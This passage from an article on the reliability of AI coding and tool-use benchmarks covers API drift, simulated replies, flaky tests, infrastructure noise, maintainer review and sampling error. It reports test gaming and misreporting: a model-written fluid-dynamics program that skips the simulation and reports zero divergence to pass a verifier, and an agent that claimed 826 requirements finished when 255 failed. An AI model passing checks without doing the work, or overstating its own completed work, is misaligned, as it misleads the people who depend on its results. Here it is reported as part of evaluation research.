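*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as showing that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs are no longer available. That figure is too high because it includes parsing errors caused by the benchmark's own processing of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Without those errors, about 60% of the calls worked. The other 40% failed, which is still a serious problem for a benchmark that was only months old.

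Guo and colleagues also couldn't reproduce some of ToolBench's published scores. ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, had scored 57.0% on one group of tasks, but 34.0% when they ran it again. Changes in the services may not fully explain the differences, because ToolBench's grader, GPT-3.5, was also inconsistent about which tasks were solvable. Three runs of another model with the same settings scored 46.5%, 50.5% and 55.0%.

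### Recorded and simulated replies

StableToolBench combines three of the designs. When a model calls an API, the system first searches a cache of earlier replies for a call with the same arguments. If it finds none, it calls the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply based on the documentation and up to five real examples. The system saves any new reply in the cache.

To test this, Guo and colleagues switched off half of the tools that still worked. Scores for the eight set-ups they tested changed by at most two points with the new system, but had fallen considerably without it.

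Repeatability depends on having a large cache and sharing it. When Guo and colleagues reran the methods that had helped fill the cache, it supplied about 97% of the replies. For newer models, which made different calls, it supplied 76% to 91%. A small cache with only ToolBench's original records supplied about 12%. The simulator also affects results. One model's score ranged from 73.2% to 77.3% depending on the version and settings of GPT-4 Turbo, which served as the simulator.

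A stable score can still be wrong if the simulated replies are unrealistic. Human judges couldn't reliably tell real replies from simulated ones, but a realistic reply can still contain false information. Guo and colleagues accept such errors for questions such as today's weather, where they ask only that the temperature be reasonable.

The team's next paper, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), tried to make the simulation more faithful by training a small language model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 requests and replies from 7,437 APIs. Some of the pairs were real and GPT-4o generated the others. For successful calls to APIs that weren't in the training data, MirrorAPI's replies had a BLEU score of 35.6 out of 100 against the real ones, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o. For APIs in the training data, MirrorAPI scored between 74 and 86. BLEU is a weak test here as well, since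 a reply with one wrong digit in an ID would score highly but could ruin the next call.

A better test is to compare models' scores with simulated services to their scores with real ones. Guo and colleagues wrote 158 new tasks for working APIs and ran three models on them, each with replies from the real APIs, from MirrorAPI and from GPT-4o. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, but they were much lower when GPT-4o simulated them.

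But MirrorAPI is more predictable than real web services. The researchers removed training examples in which a service didn't behave as documented, and the simulator doesn't imitate connection failures. It also receives only the documentation and the current request, so if a model books a room and then asks for a list of its bookings, the simulator has no record of the first request. The cache has the same limitation because it returns the same saved reply before and after the booking. The working copies in *Agent-Diff* avoid this by keeping a database.

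### The case for live services

Bandi and colleagues prefer live services because simplified mocks tend to leave out difficulties that are part of the job. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that involve 36 servers and 220 tools. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, and most pass requests on to outside services such as Slack and GitHub. These services limit how often a program can call them, split long results into pages and sometimes return temporary errors.

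The results give some support to this argument. Failing to recover from a tool error was the main cause of 10.3% of the failures the researchers diagnosed. A mock that always replied correctly would have hidden this weakness.

Live services make results less repeatable. Fixing a container's version keeps the MCP server the same, but the service behind it can still change. To limit the effect, the task writers chose facts that should stay valid during the evaluation, and the grading instructions generally accept numbers within 5% of the expected value. Bandi and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from May 2026 and say that a few tasks may become impossible or trivially easy.

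LiveMCPBench, by contrast, includes tasks whose answers change over time, such as finding current news or stock prices. It has no fixed answers, so a language model judges whether the agent completed the key steps. The best judge agreed with human graders on about 80% of runs. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Mo and colleagues also left out servers that require an access key, which makes the benchmark easier for others to run. But many services with private accounts need such a key, so this choice excludes a lot of ordinary office work.

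### Correct code with changing output

Even in a well-isolated sandbox, correct code can produce different output each time. Here are two replies that the booking service might send to the same correct program on different runs:

```json
{"id": "b7f3", "created": "2027-03-01T09:15:02Z", "rooms": [12, 7]}
{"id": "c019", "created": "2027-03-01T09:15:40Z", "rooms": [7, 12]}
```

A test that compares the complete text would accept at most one of them. The usual remedy is normalisation, which removes irrelevant differences before the comparison:

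| Difference | Normalisation | Possible false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Generated ID | Replace each ID with a label, such as `ID1`, everywhere it appears | If every ID gets the same label, the test can't detect a program that cancels the wrong booking |
| Time of creation | Set the sandbox's clock to a fixed time, or accept any time during the run | If the test ignores all dates, it accepts a booking for the wrong day |
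| Order of results | Sort both lists | If the user asked for the cheapest room first, the test accepts the wrong order |

Normalisation should therefore follow the task description.

### Failures outside the model's control

Network faults and rate limits require repetition instead. Suppose a correct program makes five calls, and each has a 1% chance of failing for outside reasons. All five succeed with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of correct runs fail. A model that should score 80% would get about 76%. With ten calls, about the average for MCP-Atlas's reference solutions, 9.6% of correct runs would fail. These failures can also change rankings, because an agent that makes more calls is more likely to encounter one.

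If the program retries each failed call once, and the failures are independent, the loss falls from 4.9% to about 0.05%. Failures during an outage aren't independent, so the evaluator should repeat the whole run later. After a rate-limit error, the program needs to wait before retrying. Evaluators can also record outside failures separately instead of counting them as wrong answers. To test how a model handles errors, they can deliberately cause the same errors for every model.

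Tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for example because the result depends on how quickly another process finishes. This matters most when an answer has to pass every test. If a task has 100 tests and each wrongly fails 0.1% of the time, about 9.5% of correct answers will fail.

The standard precaution against flaky tests is to run the reference solution repeatedly and remove any test that fails, as Le Hai and colleagues did with ten runs. This catches very flaky tests, but a test that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all ten. Rerunning only the tests that a model's answer failed can hide a real fault, because the generated code itself may be unreliable. If the reference solution passes all 100 runs of a test and the model's answer passes 95, the fault is probably in the answer.

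The model also causes scores to vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely token. If two equally good agents each run once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one agent is better. Averaging ten runs of each agent reduces that standard deviation to about 0.7 points. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which ranks agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, generally averages repeated runs of the whole task set, according to Epoch AI.

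### Memory, processors and time

Repeating a test on the same machines doesn't reveal errors caused by the machines themselves. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies how much memory and processor capacity each task should have. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six different limits, from exactly the specified amount to no limit at all:

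| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within noise |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising capacity to as much as three times the specified amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the model solve more tasks. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python libraries, which uses up all the memory if the limit is tight. Other models write the calculations themselves and need much less. A generous memory limit therefore favours models that rely on large tools.

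The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, possibly because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this formally. It recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the set-ups match. The main experiments used only Claude models, so the size of the effect on other models is uncertain.

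Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. If the two amounts are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would have succeeded.

Sometimes a task won't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

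### Keeping a benchmark working

Environments also need maintenance, because a fixed container can still depend on things outside it. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid approach. Others had tests that didn't match the instructions. After the repairs, one agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher.

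For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method, running tasks with ample spare capacity and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. Scores therefore depend less on server speed, but an agent gets no credit for finishing quickly.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which old results remain usable. A change in the first number means the tasks or the environment have changed, so evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so they can regrade saved answers. A change in the third leaves existing scores valid. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

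## Comparisons of test passes with fuller judgements of the work

Even a test that always gives the same verdict checks only part of what makes code useful. Maintainers also need to read the code and change it later. Functional tests miss many security flaws too, as the SusVibes results showed. Researchers have therefore begun to compare test results with broader judgements of the work.

### Asking maintainers to review passing patches

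The most direct comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers (the developers who decide which changes a project accepts) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. Nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

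The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that the code is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers would merge 25 of those patches. The adjusted merge rate is 25/0.68, or about 37%, which reduces the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate from 35 points to 23. In the study, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

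Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests even though they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passes had poor code quality, so its merge rate was barely higher.

METR's results show that passing patches from the models it tested often needed more work before a project could use them. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing code fit to merge. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

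### Writing the maintainers' criteria down

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has maintainers write their criteria in advance, so they don't have to review every new model's patches from scratch. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which skills a benchmark rewards.

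Some criteria are blocking, and an answer that fails any of these scores zero. Other answers get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%.

Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average score, not the share of its answers that a maintainer would merge. If one answer scores zero because it fails a blocking criterion and another scores 80%, the average is 40%, although half of the answers cleared every blocking criterion. No answer can score more than 100%, so if all tasks count equally, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's answers must have cleared every blocking criterion, and the true share could be much higher.

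Some criteria cover things the task doesn't mention. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the model has to fix both. The audits of SWE-bench counted unstated requirements as faults, but this one seems fair because a programmer who reads the code can find the other bug. Nobody could have worked out from the pylint issue that a new function had to be named `get_annotation`.

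### Passing most of the tests but finishing few assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what is required as well as write the code. Each of its 101 assignments uses a different real project. The agent joins a simulated software company with a brief handoff note, and must gather the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records before it can write the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

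*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 seven. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. The assignments are also large, with reference solutions that add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

Both percentages describe the same runs, so most of the gap comes from requiring a model to pass every test in an assignment. GPT-6 Astra's failures were spread over nearly all the assignments. If they had all fallen in the same 37% of assignments, it would have completed the other 63%. It also fell well short on the assignments it didn't complete, passing only about 60% of their tests on average, with each assignment counted equally.

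To test whether the agents had simply not found out what to build, Lei and colleagues gave two models the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed any more assignments. This is surprising because, if each assignment had six independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would raise the share of assignments completed from 6% (0.63⁶) to 24% (0.79⁶). Since the number completed didn't rise, most assignments probably contain some part that the model rarely gets right, however well it knows the requirements.

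In Cornelißen, Opus 5.5 never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait for an answer. But the agent knew the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to one. It also reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of them failed their tests. A team could save a lot of time with a model like this, but somebody would have to check what it had left out. Real colleagues might also behave differently from the simulated ones, which are all played by another language model.

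The gap between partial and complete success is smaller on some other benchmarks. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on Stripe Evals, which tests payment integrations, the average score was 78.1% and 29.4% of runs passed every required check. Strict scoring doesn't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (2026) simulates 56 days of office work, and an agent must meet every responsibility without taking a prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

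### Full marks without solving the equations

A perfect score can also be misleading if the tests don't require the skill the task is named for. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models repair old software that no longer ran and rebuild industrial programs from written specifications. Verifiers hidden from the models graded the results. One task was to write a computational fluid dynamics program, which predicts how liquids and gases move.

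Such a program normally divides space into a grid and solves the equations of motion numerically, because most flows have no exact formula. A few simple flows do have one, and the specification printed the formulas for the flows in the test. One 134-line program had no grid and just evaluated them. Here is an invented function that does the same for a well-known pattern of swirling flow:

```python
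from math import sin, cos, exp

def flow(x, y, t, viscosity):
    decay = exp(-2 * viscosity * t)
    return {
        "u": sin(x) * cos(y) * decay,
        "v": -cos(x) * sin(y) * decay,
        "divergence": 0.0,
    }
```

The values `u` and `v` are the fluid's speeds in two directions. Divergence measures whether fluid is appearing or vanishing at a point, and it should be zero if the fluid can't be compressed. A numerical solver needs a careful method to keep it close to zero. Like this function, the 134-line program simply reported zero, and the verifier accepted that value without checking it. When the researchers renamed one item in the program's output, without changing any calculation, the program got full marks.

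They recommend recalculating such values from the program's other output. That would catch a solver that misreports its divergence, but not the function above, because the exact formulas do have zero divergence. A better test of whether a program solves the equations would include a flow with no known formula.

The three strongest models wrote real solvers, with between 477 and 1,560 lines of solver code. They may well have had the skill, but the evidence is in their code, not their scores. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the scores demonstrated this skill. A pass shows only that a model can deliver a program that works with the specified interface.

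Testing on cases that the model hasn't seen makes shortcuts harder. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), models build AI agents on request. They can try the agents on a few example cases, but the agents are accepted or rejected based on other cases. None of the models came close to meeting all the requirements of the 25 tasks. One recurring problem was code that fitted the examples too closely.

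### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. Over five tries:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%
- the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 33%

These are the pass@5 and pass^5 introduced earlier. Pass^5 matters to a company that sends one unchecked answer to each of five customers, because at least one of those answers will usually be wrong.

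In the software-repair tasks from Liu, Dai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 restored all ten old programs at least once, but only five of them in every recorded run. It rebuilt PyMOL, a program for viewing molecules, in two of six runs. Some runs may have failed because of technical problems outside the model's control, since the table includes all recorded runs.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office work with 100 tasks, ran each model three times on every task:

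| Model | Average of single runs | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 68.2% chance of solving each task on every attempt, then over three attempts it would solve 97% of tasks at least once and 32% every time. The real figures are closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty. The model solved 50 tasks in all three attempts, 16 in none, and the other 34 in only some. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. Fable 5.2 was more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to succeed at least once, but less likely to succeed all three times.

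### Sampling error

A benchmark also contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, so part of every score is luck. For a score p (as a fraction) on n independent tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate for that source. GPT-4o's 60% on the 395 tasks in WAPIIBench has a margin of about 5 points either way. A score of 50% on the 28 tasks from real code has a margin of about 18.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 68%.

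The formula is unreliable when there are few tasks and the score is near 0% or 100%. It would give a model that solved none of 101 assignments a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval is more suitable, and gives a range of about 4% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed eight assignments in SWE-CoWork. Opus 5.5 completed seven, or about 7%, which is well within that range.

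Two models usually answer the same tasks, so the evidence that one is better can be strong even if their intervals overlap. Suppose model A solves 237 of 395 tasks and model B solves 221. If A solved everything that B did and 16 more, its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If A alone solved 66 tasks and B alone solved 50, the same lead could easily be due to chance.

When many models are compared, some large gaps will appear by luck. On *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 10.8 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 18.2. The lead was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 190 pairs of models and settings compared, though it would look convincing for two models chosen in advance.

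### Errors that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for flaws in the benchmark itself. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, adding more tasks of the same quality would narrow the interval without making the score more accurate. The same is true if the model has memorized answers to some of the tasks.

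The tasks may also be unrepresentative. WAPIIBench covers only four services, and GPT-4o did far better on Google Calendar than on the other three. The 5-point margin therefore applies only to similar tasks on these four services. The uncertainty is much greater for a programmer who uses another API, because four services are a tiny sample.

The prompt can affect a score more than the choice of tasks does. GPT-4o's score with the endpoint given has a margin of error of about 4 points, but the score fell by 18 points after the small changes to the prompt and the grading software.

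Broader judgements have sampling error too. METR's adjustment depends on the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which comes from only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. METR says its published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### Scores that are too low

The studies of maintainers and simulated companies suggest that pass rates overstate what models can do, but they can also understate it. Several models scored zero on WAPIIBench only because of their output format, and strict tests also reject some good work.

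Liu, Dai and colleagues found 28 defects in their own verifiers, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. They had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. Several models giving the same answer that was marked wrong proved a useful warning sign. For example, three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference, which turned out to use a scale factor that the specification never defined. The researchers also tried solving the tasks with the methods the specifications prescribed, and found four accuracy limits that those methods couldn't meet.

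The software that runs a model can also cause failures. GLM-5.3 flash at first produced no code in these tests because it sometimes took half an hour over a single step, and the software timed out after about six minutes without a reply. After the researchers fixed this, the model passed seven of the 13 reconstruction tasks. In a separate trial, doubling its step limit turned a complete failure on the circuit-simulator task into a pass.

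METR looked for false fails by showing its maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue. This suggests that strict tests don't explain much of the gap between pass rates and merge rates, but with so few issues, the true rate of false fails could be as high as 19%.

### Tracking progress

Pass rates are still the easiest way to follow models over time. Once the tests exist, scoring a new model takes only computing time, whereas METR had to pay maintainers by the hour to read patches. Tests are also practical to repeat. For the DeepSWE benchmark, Epoch AI reports results from four runs of the full task set for each model and setting, with an interval for the variation between runs.

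Pass rates can overstate how useful models are and still correctly show that models are improving. In METR's study, merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than pass rates, but METR calls this only weak evidence of slower progress. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.
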